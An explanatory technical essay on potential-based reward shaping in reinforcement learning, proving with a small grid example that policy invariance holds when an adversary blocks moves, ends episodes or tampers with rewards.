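# Reward shaping and optimal policies in reinforcement learning when an adversary interferes

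## Reward shaping, optimal policies and kinds of interference

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a computer program, the agent, learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. The reward is a number the agent receives after each action, set by a rule that the task's designer writes. Reward shaping adds further rewards during training so that the agent learns faster. Badly chosen additions can teach the agent a different task from the intended one, but one form of extra reward never does this, according to a theorem from 1999. The theorem applies to a single agent in an environment whose rules stay fixed. In many tasks, someone interferes with the agent, such as an opponent in a game, an attacker who feeds it false sensor readings, or a supervisor with a stop button. Whether the theorem's guarantee still holds depends on exactly how they interfere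 and on what "best behaviour" means when they are present.

### States, actions and return

The usual model of such a task is the Markov decision process. Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, defines it by a set of states, a set of actions, a reward for each step, the probability of each possible next state, and a starting state, which may be random. "Markov" means that the probabilities of the next state depend only on the current state and action, not on how the agent got there.

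In a small example map, an agent starts in cell S and has to reach a goal cell G. The bridge route takes two steps, from S to B and from B to G. A detour through cells L1 and L2 takes three. The cells are the states and the steps are the actions. The only reward is 1, for the step that enters G, which also ends the episode (one attempt at the task). The agent has a choice only at S, since every other cell has a single way onward.

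Rewards that come later count for less. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much less, and the sum that results is the return:

return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

With γ = 0.9, the bridge gives no reward on its first step and a reward of 1 on its second, so its return is 0.9 × 1 = 0.90. The detour gives the same reward on its third step, so its return is 0.9² = 0.81.

A policy is a rule for what the agent does in each state, possibly at random. An optimal policy is one with the highest expected return, and on this map it takes the bridge. Grand-Clément proves that when there are finitely many states and actions, some optimal policy always picks the same action in a given state, so remembering the past or choosing at random cannot improve on it. Several policies can be optimal, for instance when two routes tie, so results about shaping concern the *set* of optimal policies.

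The proof runs through the value of a state, v(s), the best expected return that the agent can get from s onwards. Values obey the Bellman equation,

v(s) = maxₐ E[ r + γv(s') ],

where s' is the next state and E stands for the expected value. In words, a state is worth the immediate reward plus the discounted worth of wherever the agent lands, for the best available action. On the map one can work backwards from the goal: L2 is worth 1, L1 is worth 0.9, and the detour from S is worth 0.81, as before.

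### Why designers add rewards

On a map of five cells, the agent soon finds the goal by chance. This is harder in larger tasks. Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, gives the example of a robot arm that earns its reward only after it has reached for an object, grasped it and put it in the right place. Until the arm first completes all three steps, every attempt scores zero, however close it came, and the agent has nothing to learn from. Shaping adds an extra reward F to give the agent feedback before then. The agent trains on R + F, where R is the task reward, but the designer still judges it on R alone.

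The standard cautionary example of reward shaping comes from Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*. Their agent had to keep a simulated bicycle upright and steer it to a particular place. In their first experiments, they rewarded it for driving towards the goal but did not penalise it for driving away. The agent learned to ride in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point.

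Klassen (2016), in the lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, reduces the problem to a row of four cells with the goal at the end. There is no discounting, each ordinary move gives a reward of −1, and entering the goal gives 100. Adding a bonus of 3 for each move towards the goal makes a step forward worth 2, while a step back is still worth −1. A round trip therefore gains 1, and the agent can always gain more by making another round trip before entering the goal. Going back and forth is the best behaviour in the task with reward R + F, so a better learning algorithm would only find it sooner.

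The cure is to charge for retreat what one pays for progress. The designer assigns every state s a number Φ(s), its potential, and sets the extra reward for a step from s to s' to the discounted potential of the new state minus the potential of the old one:

F(s, s') = γΦ(s') − Φ(s)

This is potential-based shaping. Klassen gives the four cells potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9. With γ = 1, a step forward still earns a bonus of 3, but a step back now incurs a penalty of 3 on top of the usual penalty of 1. A round trip therefore totals −2, the same as without shaping. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved that shaping of this form leaves the set of optimal policies unchanged, a property known as policy invariance.

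The formula doesn't require a sensible Φ, but a sensible one speeds up learning. In an experiment from the 1999 paper that Klassen describes, an agent crosses a square grid from one corner to the opposite one, with a reward of −1 per step. It moves in the intended direction with probability 0.8 and in a random direction otherwise. The potential is minus the distance to the goal divided by 0.8. Each attempted step gains roughly 0.8 of a cell, so this potential approximates the total reward for the remaining steps. Ng and colleagues report that potentials based on distance or on subgoals can cut learning time substantially. Designers can also base Φ on something the agent learns as it goes, such as an estimate of danger.

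### Four ways to interfere

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, sort attacks on learning agents by their target: the environment, the observations, the rewards, the actions or the policy. For shaping it is more useful to sort by what befalls the agent during an attempt. An adversary can block its move, end its episode, alter what it perceives or alter its reward. (Attacks on the policy itself, such as overwriting the parameters of the agent's neural network, damage the learner and leave the task as it was. They raise other problems.)

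The closest formal model of blocking comes from Tessler, Efroni and Mannor (2019), in *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning and Applications in Continuous Control*. At each step, an adversary's action replaces the agent's with probability α, much as a sudden push would throw a robot off course. In their second model, the environment always carries out a weighted average of the two actions, with weight 1 − α on the agent's and α on the adversary's. *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning via Optimal Adversary Aware Policy Optimization* (2025) uses a model similar to the second, in which the adversary adds a perturbation of limited size to every action. Tessler and colleagues prove that under replacement some deterministic policy is optimal against the worst-case adversary, whereas under averaging the agent may need to randomise.

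Ending the episode is a blunter kind of interference because it removes every later reward. In *Reinforcement Learning with a Terminator*, Tennenholtz, Merlis and colleagues (2022) give the example of a passenger who interrupts a self-driving car because the ride is uncomfortable. In their model, the chance of an interruption can depend on the earlier part of the drive as well as the present moment, which breaks the Markov property unless the state includes a record of the past. Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa (2026), in *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions*, study an operator with an emergency stop. Interference need not be malicious, as when the well-meaning operator in one of their simulations halts a spacecraft whenever it descends too fast near the ground. An agent trained only to avoid the stop learned to stay away from the ground, a mistake similar to the bicycle's.

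An adversary that alters perception leaves the world unchanged but gives the agent a false report of its state. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2020) gives an example with three states, in which the ordinary optimal policy takes action 2 in the first state and action 1 in the other two. The adversary reports the first state as the second, and the other two as the first. The policy then picks the wrong action in every state and earns no reward, while a policy that acts at random is unaffected by the false reports and earns some. A policy designed for this particular deception would take action 2 when the report shows the second state and action 1 when it shows the first, but it would go wrong in both states if the adversary responded by reporting them truthfully. Zhang and colleagues show that when the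 adversary always picks the most harmful reports for the policy in use, there may be no policy that is best from every starting state.

An adversary can also tamper with the reward. *Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes earlier attacks on Q-learning, a common algorithm that estimates the value of each action in each state. Attackers changed the reward signal during training and led the agent to adopt a policy they had chosen. When an attacker adds a term to the reward R, the tampering has the same mathematical form as shaping, and the two differ only in who chooses the term and why.

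### A guard on the bridge

Suppose a guard on the map blocks each of the agent's attempts to step from B to G with probability p. A blocked agent stays in B and tries again. This is the replacement model of Tessler and colleagues, restricted to one cell, with "stay put" as the adversary's action.

Write v for the value of standing in B. With probability 1 − p the attempt succeeds and pays 1. With probability p the agent is still in B one step later, with the same prospects, now worth 0.9v. So

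v = (1 − p) + 0.9pv, which gives v = (1 − p)/(1 − 0.9p).

Getting from S to B takes one more step, hence one more factor of 0.9:

value of the bridge = 0.9(1 − p)/(1 − 0.9p)

| Chance of a block, p | Bridge | Detour | Better route |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.900 | 0.810 | bridge |
| 0.4 | 0.844 | 0.810 | bridge |
| 10/19 (about 0.526) | 0.810 | 0.810 | tie |
| 0.8 | 0.643 | 0.810 | detour |
| 1 | 0 | 0.810 | detour |

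The two routes tie when the bridge's value equals 0.81, which reduces to 0.09 = 0.171p. For any p below 1, the agent eventually gets across. At p = 0.8 it needs five attempts on average, and the discount factor turns the lost time into lost return. Without discounting, both routes would be worth 1 for any p below 1. A guard who ended the episode instead of blocking the step would do far more damage. The bridge would then be worth only 0.9(1 − p), or 0.54 at p = 0.4, and the detour would be better once p passed 0.1. With such a guard on each route and p close to 1, the agent would have almost no reward to learn from. *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the same warning about overly aggressive attacks in general, since their effects compound over the steps of an episode.

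### Two questions that are easy to confuse

An adversary usually changes the optimal policy once its interference is strong enough. The guard doesn't change the best route at p = 0.4 but reverses the choice at p = 0.8. Optimal policies depend on transition probabilities, which a guard alters, but they can also change without an adversary. In an example from Grand-Clément, one action leads to a rewarding state with probability p and the other with probability 1 − p, so the better action switches as p passes one half. These examples don't count against shaping, because none of them contains a shaping reward.

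Shaping changes the reward but leaves the guard in place. At p = 0.8, the detour is optimal under the task reward R. If it is still optimal under R + F with the same guard, policy invariance holds in the guarded task, even though the agent would cross the bridge if it were unguarded.

Experiments can easily confuse the two. Suppose someone trains a shaped agent on the empty bridge, then posts the guard at p = 0.8, and the return falls from 0.90 to 0.643. The task changed after training, so an agent that had learned the bridge route without shaping would suffer the same drop. The drop therefore doesn't show that shaping failed under attack. A fair test has the guard in place from the start and checks whether the same policies are best with and without F.

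All of this assumes that p is fixed. To the agent, a guard who blocks at a fixed rate is part of the environment, like the slippery grid in the 1999 experiment. But if the guard notices that the agent has switched to the detour and walks over to L2, no single p describes his behavior, and the best route depends on how he will respond to the agent's choice.

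## Proofs for one agent in a fixed environment

Ng, Harada and Russell proved that adding F(s, s') = γΦ(s') − Φ(s) to the reward R does not change which policies are optimal, whatever potentials Φ the designer chooses. The theorem applies to every Markov decision process, including the map with a guard who blocks the bridge at a fixed rate. Klassen states it for tasks with finitely many states and actions.

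The γ in F must be the agent's own discount factor. Without discounting (γ = 1), the theorem also requires that, whatever the agent does, it eventually reaches an end state that it cannot leave and where it earns no further reward. The potential of that state must be zero.

According to the course notes *Reward Shaping* (2025), Porteus had already proved a similar result in 1975 and called it the transformation method. In 1999, Ng and colleagues added the partial converse that any other form of extra reward can mislead the agent in some task.

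### How the shaping rewards cancel

Suppose the agent passes through states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on. Its first shaping reward is γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀). Its second is γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁), but this comes one step later, so discounting turns it into γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁). The term γΦ(s₁) now appears once with a plus and once with a minus, and drops out. The same happens to γ²Φ(s₂) at the next step. After T steps only the two ends are left:

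total shaping = γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

The first term shrinks to zero if the task never ends, γ is below 1 and the potentials are bounded. In a task that ends, designers get the same effect by setting the potential of every end state to zero. Either way, shaping changes the return by −Φ(s₀). The agent can't influence its starting state, so it can't collect more shaping reward by choosing a different path.

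A deliberately bad potential for the map shows this in numbers. Let Φ be 0.5 at S, 0.2 at B, 1 at both L1 and L2, and 0 at the goal, so that the detour looks far more promising than the bridge. With γ = 0.9, the unguarded map then has these rewards:

| Step | Task reward | Shaping reward | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| S to B | 0 | −0.32 | −0.32 |
| B to G | 1 | −0.20 | 0.80 |
| S to L1 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
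| L1 to L2 | 0 | −0.10 | −0.10 |
| L2 to G | 1 | −1.00 | 0 |

The first step onto the bridge now gives a reward of −0.32, while the first step of the detour gives 0.40. Over the whole trip, however, the bridge returns −0.32 + 0.9 × 0.80 = 0.40, and the detour returns 0.40 − 0.9 × 0.10 = 0.31. Shaping has lowered both returns, from 0.90 and 0.81, by 0.5, the potential of S, so the bridge's return is still 0.09 higher.

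Chance doesn't change this result, because the terms cancel on each path separately. If the guard blocks the agent once, the agent stays in B for a step and gets a shaping reward of 0.9 × 0.2 − 0.2 = −0.02. The whole trip then returns 0.31, compared with 0.81 without shaping, so shaping again lowers the return by 0.5. The average over all possible trips must therefore also fall by 0.5, whatever the value of p. At p = 0.8, the shaped bridge is worth 0.143 and the shaped detour 0.31, so the detour is better by 0.167, as before.

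Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave (2022), in *Calculus on MDPs*, compare this with potential energy in physics. The energy needed to lift a load up a hill against gravity depends on the starting and ending heights, not on the route. They also prove the converse, that if a bounded reward adds up to the same total along any two infinite paths from the same starting state, it must have the form γΦ(s') − Φ(s) for some bounded Φ.

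### The same result, state by state

Adding up rewards along paths compares whole trips. Klassen goes through a proof that compares the actions available in each state instead. Let Q*(s, a) be the expected return when the agent takes action a in state s and acts optimally from then on. These action values satisfy their own Bellman equation:

Q*(s, a) = E[ R(s, a, s') + γ maxₐ′ Q*(s', a') ]

Subtract Φ(s) from both sides. Then, inside the brackets, add γΦ(s') and subtract it again. The subtracted copy can move inside the maximum, since it is the same for every next action a'. This gives

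Q*(s, a) − Φ(s) = E[ R(s, a, s') + γΦ(s') − Φ(s) + γ maxₐ′ ( Q*(s', a') − Φ(s') ) ]

The terms γΦ(s') − Φ(s) are exactly F. So Q* − Φ satisfies the Bellman equation of the task with reward R + F. With discounting, that equation has only one solution, and the action values of the shaped task are therefore

Q*′(s, a) = Q*(s, a) − Φ(s)

In any state, shaping lowers the value of every action by the same amount, so the best actions stay best. Klassen notes that the same shift applies to the action values of every policy, not just the optimal ones. A policy that falls 0.05 short of the best possible return still falls 0.05 short after shaping, which is reassuring because learning algorithms often stop at a policy that is good but not optimal.

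The transition probabilities enter this proof only through the expected value E, and adding and subtracting γΦ(s') is valid whatever state comes next. A designer who knows γ and can recognise the states before and after each step can therefore compute F without a model of the environment, and so without knowing how often the guard blocks the bridge.

### Why no other form is safe everywhere

The converse concerns extra rewards that depend on the transition (the state, the action and the next state) but aren't potential-based. Any such reward changes the optimal policy under some combination of transition rules and task rewards, though it may do no harm in a particular task.

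Suppose the designer adds a bonus of 0.2 for the step from S to B and nothing for any other step. On the unguarded map this is harmless, since the bridge was already the better route. With the guard at p = 0.8, the bonus raises the bridge's value from 0.643 to 0.843, above the detour's 0.81, so an agent that maximises R + F takes the wrong route. The bonus makes the agent choose the wrong route for every p between about 0.53 and 0.83 and doesn't change its choice outside that range.

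Parr (2024), in *Shaping*, extends the point about round trips to any closed loop of states. Without discounting, the shaping rewards around the loop must add up to zero. Giving a robot soccer player a bonus each time it gets the ball breaks this rule, because the robot gets no penalty when it loses contact. The robot may then vibrate against the ball and never try to score.

To prove the converse, one has to build a task in which a given F does damage. Lu, Schwartz and Givigi (2014), in *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations for General-Sum Stochastic Games*, who extend the theorem to games with several players, use a construction close to the one from 1999. It has three states. From s₁ the agent can go straight to s₃, where it stays for ever, or it can go to s₃ by way of s₂. Assume that staying in s₃ earns no shaping reward. (When γ is below 1, one can always arrange this by subtracting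 a constant from F, which changes no optimal policy.) The difference in shaping reward between the indirect and the direct route is

Δ = F(s₁, s₂) + γF(s₂, s₃) − F(s₁, s₃)

If Δ were zero for every choice of s₁ and s₂, F would be potential-based, with Φ(s) = −F(s, s₃). So when F is not potential-based, Δ is nonzero for some s₁ and s₂. Suppose Δ is positive there, so that F adds more reward to the indirect route than to the direct one. Let the task reward be Δ/2 for the direct step and zero for every other step. Under the task reward alone, the direct route earns Δ/2 more than the indirect one. Shaping adds Δ more to the indirect route than to the direct one, so the indirect route then earns Δ/2 more. If Δ is negative, the indirect route is optimal under the same task reward, and shaping makes the direct route optimal instead.

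The task in this construction is tailored to F, but Jenner and colleagues prove a similar result for a designer who has some knowledge of the real task. Suppose the designer knows that certain steps are impossible, for instance that an agent on a grid cannot jump diagonally or walk through a wall, but knows nothing about the probabilities of the remaining steps. Potential-based shaping is still the only form that is safe in every environment consistent with this knowledge, provided that wherever a state can lead to either of two next states, the agent has different actions that could lead to each. Otherwise, no compatible environment would let the agent choose between the two, so shaping could not distort that choice.

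### Changes that are safe only under known rules

Knowing the exact transition probabilities does help. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, work out every change of reward that leaves a known task's optimal policies unchanged. They study reward learning, in which a program infers a reward from human behaviour or judgements and can often narrow it down only to a set of candidates.

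One of these changes, called S'-redistribution, shifts reward between the possible outcomes of a single action while keeping the average the same. With the guard at p = 0.8, an attempt to step from B to G fails four times in five. The designer can add 0.25 to the agent's reward for each blocked attempt and subtract 1 for each successful one. Every action keeps its value because 0.8 × 0.25 − 0.2 × 1 = 0. But if the guard leaves, the agent never receives the 0.25 and always loses the 1, which cancels the reward for reaching the goal. The agent then takes the detour even though the bridge is open. A potential-based reward would have preserved the optimal policy with or without the guard.

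The full family is larger. Skalse and colleagues prove that a new reward R₂ has the same optimal policies as the old one in a given task exactly when some function Ψ of the state satisfies

E[ R₂(s, a, s') + γΨ(s') ] ≤ Ψ(s)

for every state and action, with equality for the actions that were optimal under the old reward and for no others. Ψ acts as the value function of the new task. Potential-based shaping always meets this condition, with Ψ equal to the old optimal value minus Φ. To use the rest of the family, a designer would have to know which actions are optimal, and a designer who knew that would hardly need to train an agent with shaping.

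Skalse and colleagues also prove that a reward change that is harmless in one environment can greatly distort the rewards in another. For any two environments with the same states and actions, and any choice of expected reward for each action, some S'-redistribution leaves every action value in the first environment unchanged but produces the chosen rewards in the second, for every state and action where the transition probabilities differ. The result requires rewards that can vary with the next state, as shaping rewards do. Any difference in the probabilities is enough, although a tiny one would require very large rewards. An adversary who blocks moves changes the transition probabilities, so a shaping method tuned to the undisturbed environment is not protected from this distortion unless its extra reward is potential-based.

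Potential-based shaping also has the advantage, over much of the larger family, of preserving the whole ranking of policies, because it adds −Φ(s₀) to every policy's return. The condition on Ψ protects only the optimal actions and lets the designer reorder the rest, so a nearly optimal policy could rank below a poor one. Skalse and colleagues point out that practical algorithms often miss the optimum, and that it may be prudent to preserve the whole ranking.

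### A fixed potential as a starting guess

Q-learning can keep its estimates in a table, with one entry for each action in each state. Every entry has to start somewhere, often at zero. After each step from s to s' with reward r, the algorithm corrects the entry for the action it took:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α[ r + γ maxₐ′ Q(s', a') − Q(s, a) ]

The learning rate α, between 0 and 1, sets the size of the correction. *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2003) compares two such learners. One receives shaping rewards and starts from a table Q₀, while the other receives only the task reward and starts from Q₀ + Φ. Wiewiora proves that if both learners go through the same sequence of steps, their tables change by the same amounts throughout.

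The proof is by induction. Before any learning, neither table has changed, so the changes agree. Suppose they have agreed up to some point. Each entry in the unshaped learner's table then exceeds the matching entry in the shaped learner's table by the potential of its state. In the square brackets of the unshaped learner's update rule, this difference adds γΦ(s') through the maximum and subtracts Φ(s) through the last term. The net addition, γΦ(s') − Φ(s), equals the extra reward that the shaped learner receives, so the two brackets are equal and the next changes agree.

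In an example with the bad potential from the table above, α = 0.5 and Q₀ = 0, both learners step from S to B. The shaped learner receives a reward of −0.32 and lowers its entry for the bridge from 0 to −0.16. The unshaped learner starts with 0.5 for each action at S and 0.2 at B. The bracketed term in its update is 0 + 0.9 × 0.2 − 0.5 = −0.32, so its entry for the bridge falls from 0.5 to 0.34. For both learners, the bridge's entry is now 0.16 below that of the untried detour.

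They will also behave alike if they choose actions by the differences between entries rather than their absolute size. Most common rules work this way. A greedy agent takes the action with the highest entry, an ε-greedy agent does the same but occasionally acts at random, and a soft-max agent favours actions with higher entries without excluding the others. The proof assumes nothing about where the steps came from, so it holds whether or not a guard was on the bridge.

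This helps explain policy invariance, because a fixed potential amounts to a first guess about the values of states, and enough experience overrides that guess. Wiewiora concludes that when values are stored in a table, one might as well initialize the table with Φ and leave the rewards alone. The result also covers Sarsa, a close relative of Q-learning, and other methods that update estimates from one step to the next. It does not carry over directly to continuous states, where there is no finite table to fill in. Shaping may keep some advantage there, since the designer can use any function of the state as a potential even when the agent's representation of the state is limited. Wiewiora left that case to later work.

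### Potentials that change during learning

A danger estimate that the agent improves as it gathers data is not a fixed potential. Devlin and Kudenko (2012), in *Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping*, proved that the guarantee survives such changes if each state keeps the potential it had when the agent arrived there. Write Φₖ for the potential in force at time k. For a step that leaves s, reached at time k, and arrives in s' at time k + 1, the shaping reward is

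F = γΦₖ₊₁(s') − Φₖ(s)

When the agent reaches s₁, shaping adds γΦ₁(s₁) to its reward. When the agent leaves, shaping subtracts Φ₁(s₁), which discounting turns into γΦ₁(s₁). These terms cancel even if the learner has revised the potential of s₁ in the meantime, because the subtraction uses the potential from when the agent arrived. As long as the potentials stay bounded, all the shaping terms cancel as before except −Φ₀(s₀), which was fixed before the agent first acted. From a state s at time k onwards, shaping changes the value of every action by −Φₖ(s), so the order of the actions stays the same. This holds whatever the reason for a revision, even if it is a response to what the agent has just done.

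It would seem natural to use the newest potential for both states, so that F = γΦₖ₊₁(s') − Φₖ₊₁(s). Each step then looks like ordinary potential-based shaping, but the sum no longer cancels. Every step leaves behind a residue of

γᵏ[ Φₖ(s) − Φₖ₊₁(s) ],

the discounted fall in a state's potential while the agent was in it. Suppose that on the map the learner lowers the potential of L1 from 1 to 0.8 while the agent stands there. With the newest potential on both sides, the step from L1 to L2 earns 0.9 − 0.8 = 0.1 instead of −0.1. The detour's return rises from 0.31 to 0.49, which is more than the 0.40 for the bridge. A potential that falls with every visit, as a measure of novelty does, would pay the agent in this way again and again. With the old figure for L1, the step still earns −0.1 and the bridge stays ahead. Stored steps that the agent replays later call for the same care.

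*Reward Shaping* has a short proof for tasks with a fixed number of steps. The proof works backwards from the last step and uses a separate potential for each time step from the outset, which makes the time-varying case look like the natural one.

Devlin and Kudenko's theorem holds even if the potential never converges. They were arguing against a published view that the potential must converge before the agent can, and they tested agents with random potentials that never stabilised. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) relies on the theorem to keep improving a potential throughout training, with guidance from a model that interprets images and text.

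When the potential changes during learning, however, shaping is no longer equivalent to setting the table's starting values, because those can include Φ₀ but not later revisions. Suppose the potential of s' has changed by the time the agent first steps into it. The shaped learner's correction uses the new potential and the unshaped learner's uses the old one. Their entries for the action taken in s diverge by αγ times the change, while their entries for the other actions in s don't, so the two learners may rank the actions differently. Resetting the table after every revision would discard what the agent had learned. Devlin and Kudenko note that for a single agent the disagreement is temporary, since both learners still converge to an optimal policy under the usual conditions.

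### Learning speed and reaching the optimum

Those usual conditions are demanding. For tabular Q-learning, Devlin and Kudenko list that the agent tries every action in every state infinitely often, that rewards are bounded, and that both exploration and the learning rate fall to zero. Policy invariance guarantees that shaping leaves the optimal policies unchanged, but not that an agent will learn one, or learn one quickly. Bahrpeyma finds well-established theory on when a solution of the shaped task also solves the original, but much less on when the shaped task is easier.

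If the potential equals the true optimal value of each state, all optimal values in the shaped task are zero. Parr observes that value iteration, which repeatedly applies the Bellman equation to its own estimates, then needs only one pass when it starts from zero. But finding those values amounts to solving the task, so Lu and colleagues advise trying to approximate them well.

At the other extreme, *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* (2026) warns that a bad potential can slow learning by any amount, because it can steer exploration away from the useful parts of the task. The paper proposes taking potentials from a language model, but its pilot experiment ran without shaping, so the effect on learning speed is untested. Wiewiora's equivalence helps to explain the slowdown, because potentials have the same effect as starting values. In a task where the agent has to find a goal,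 starting values that are too low can make the search exponentially long in the number of states and actions. If they are too high, an agent in an environment without randomness needs only polynomial time, because each attempt that goes worse than expected leads it to try something new.

Parr considers the damage from a terrible potential limited, since the optimal policy remains unchanged. That is true for an agent that explores enough and has the time. But on the map with the bad potential, a greedy Q-learner with α = 0.5 and a table of zeros settles on the detour, although the bridge is optimal with or without shaping. If the agent tries the bridge first, the bridge's entry drops to −0.16 and the agent switches to the detour. If it tries the detour first, the detour's entry rises to 0.20. In both cases the detour's entry then climbs towards 0.31 while the bridge's stays at or below zero,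 so the agent never learns that the bridge is worth 0.40.

An ε-greedy agent would eventually escape, because its random moves keep taking it back to the bridge. Agents that use neural networks instead of tables have weaker guarantees. Many of them train one network to act and another to estimate returns, partly from its own earlier estimates. *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* claims that invariance carries over to such agents as long as the estimating network receives the shaped reward consistently. Bahrpeyma finds that existing theory gives only limited guidance on how shaping that changes during training interacts with neural networks, estimates built on other estimates, and replayed data.

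## Proofs with an adversary in the environment

The shaping rewards along each path still cancel when an adversary interferes with the agent's moves. With a few extra conditions, this cancellation is enough to extend the 1999 theorem from a guard with fixed habits to one who does as much harm as he can, and then to games in which the guard has his own aims.

### A guard with a fixed policy

Many cleverer guards are also part of the environment, like the guard who blocks the bridge at a fixed rate. A guard may patrol between the two routes, or walk towards whichever one the agent has taken. If his next move depends only on where he and the agent are now, possibly with some randomness, one can write each state as a pair, such as "agent in B, guard on the bridge". Every pair then has fixed probabilities for what comes next, so the task is an ordinary Markov decision process and the 1999 theorem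 applies unchanged. A guard with a memory only requires more information in the state, such as the number of steps left if he rests for ten steps after each block.

Treating other players as part of the environment is exact while their policies stay fixed, but it fails once they learn, because the transition probabilities that the agent faces then change (Garrido-Merchán, 2026, *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*). The usual proof that Q-learning converges assumes that these probabilities stay fixed. Policy invariance doesn't need this assumption, because the cancellation argument applies to each path separately, and on every path the shaping rewards add up to −Φ(s₀), regardless of why the guard acted as he did.

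### The most harmful guard

A designer who doesn't know the guard's habits may want a policy that holds up against any of them. The standard model for this is the robust Markov decision process. As Grand-Clément defines it, the transition probabilities are unknown but belong to a given set, which could contain every blocking rate from 0 to 0.4. The agent commits to a policy. An adversary, often called Nature, then picks the member of the set that gives this policy the lowest expected return. A worst-case optimal policy makes that lowest return as high as possible:

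max_π min_σ J(π, σ)

Here π is the agent's policy, σ is the adversary's choice, and J(π, σ) is the expected return when the two meet.

Potential-based shaping leaves the worst-case optimal policies unchanged. Published work does not appear to state this for unknown transition probabilities, but it follows in a few lines. Fix π and σ. Together they make some paths likelier than others, but on each path the shaping rewards add up to −Φ(s₀). The expected return with shaping is therefore

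J_F(π, σ) = J(π, σ) − E[Φ(s₀)]

The last term doesn't depend on σ, so the choice that harms a policy most without shaping also harms it most with shaping:

min_σ J_F(π, σ) = min_σ J(π, σ) − E[Φ(s₀)]

Nor does the term depend on π. The worst-case return of every policy shifts by the same amount, and the policies keep their order.

To check this on the map, let the guard choose any blocking rate up to 0.4, and let Φ be −0.04 at B and zero everywhere else, as a mild warning about the bridge. Stepping from S to B now costs the agent 0.9 × 0.04 = 0.036. A blocked attempt earns it 0.04 − 0.036 = 0.004, and a successful one earns 0.04 on top of the task reward. At p = 0.4 the value of B satisfies

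v = 0.6 × 1.04 + 0.4 × (0.004 + 0.9v)

which gives v = 0.9775, up from 0.9375 without shaping. From S, the bridge route is worth −0.036 + 0.9 × 0.9775 = 0.844, the same as before, and the detour is still worth 0.810. It may look as if the 0.004 softens each block and gives the guard a reason to choose another rate. But a block also delays the 0.04 for crossing by one step, and discounting makes that delay cost exactly 0.004. So p = 0.4 is still the worst he can do.

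The proof puts no limit on how the adversary chooses. He may use one fixed blocking rate or react to everything the agent has done. Algorithms for finding a worst-case optimal policy need much stronger assumptions. Abate, Badings and colleagues (2025), in *Best-Effort Policies for Robust Markov Decision Processes*, note that the problem is NP-hard for general sets of transition probabilities, so no polynomial-time method is known. Researchers therefore usually assume rectangularity, which means that the adversary's choice in one state doesn't restrict his choice in another. A single guard violates this if the state leaves out his position, since he can't block the steps out of B and L2 at once. A rectangular model of the five-cell map would in effect put a guard on each route. The computed policy may then be too cautious, but shaping doesn't cause this.

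The result doesn't depend on taking averages either, because the shift is the same on every path from a given start. Some designers judge a policy by its conditional value-at-risk, which Grand-Clément defines as the expected return over the worst fraction of outcomes, such as the worst tenth. From a single starting state, shaping changes this figure by −Φ(s₀) for every policy. With several possible starting states, they must all have the same potential for this to hold.

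### An adversary who picks the reward

In the nearest published result, the adversary chooses the reward but does not change the transitions. Liu, Summa and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior-Discriminative Reward Shaping for Reward-Robust Reinforcement Learning*, consider designers who only approximately trust their reward function and so train the agent against the worst reward in some set around it. Such a set usually contains families of rewards that differ only by potential-based shaping and therefore rank all policies alike. The adversary gains nothing in theory by moving within a family, but it estimates its progress from a limited number of trial runs, and noise in those estimates can make it move among equivalent rewards anyway. The paper therefore keeps one representative of each family, which Liu and colleagues prove leaves every policy's worst-case return unchanged. In their experiments,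 agents trained this way earned higher returns and lost less when the rewards later shifted.

The proof uses the same shift in return as the one above, for a bounded potential, but it also needs the potential of the starting state to be zero. When a designer adds one Φ, all returns shift by the same amount. Here, each reward in a family has its own potential, so the shift could differ from one reward to another. Ignoring these shifts can change which policies are optimal in the worst case. In a two-state example from the paper, the agent chooses once between two actions, and the adversary sets the reward for each anywhere from 0 to 1. The adversary can set both to 0, so every policy has a worst-case return of 0. If one subtracts the second reward from both, so that (0, 1) becomes (−1, 0), and ignores the shift, the two actions are no longer tied, because the first has a worst-case return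 of −1 and the second has 0.

### Conditions on the potential and the state

The worst-case proof requires a bounded potential so that the final term of the path, γᵀΦ(s_T), shrinks to zero as T grows. Any fixed potential on a finite map is bounded, but a learned one may keep growing, and an adversary could steer the agent to states where the potential grows fastest.

Without discounting, shaping with a bounded potential is guaranteed to preserve the optimal policies only if the agent is sure to reach an end state, which an adversary may be able to prevent. Suppose γ = 1 and guards permanently close both routes, so every policy has a task return of 0. Take the bad potential from before, with 0.5 at S, 0.2 at B and 1 at L1 and L2. An agent stuck in B has collected 0.2 − 0.5 = −0.3 in shaping rewards, while an agent stuck in L2 has collected 0.5. Shaping therefore makes the detour the only optimal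 route, although the two routes were tied without it.

The adversary also must not choose the starting state unless all the states available to it have the same potential. Otherwise the shift −Φ(s₀) would depend on its choice, and shaping could change which starting state is worst for the agent.

If the potential depends on where the guard is, as a danger estimate probably would, the state has to include his position. Suppose he walks onto the bridge while the agent waits in B. The state changes from "B, guard absent" to "B, guard present". The shaping reward is γ times the potential of the new state minus the potential of the old one, and it cancels like any other. If the designer instead uses the guard's latest position in both terms, each move the guard makes leaves a residue, just as revising the potential does when the designer uses the newest version in both terms. A guard who knew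 this could time his moves so that the residues favoured the wrong route.

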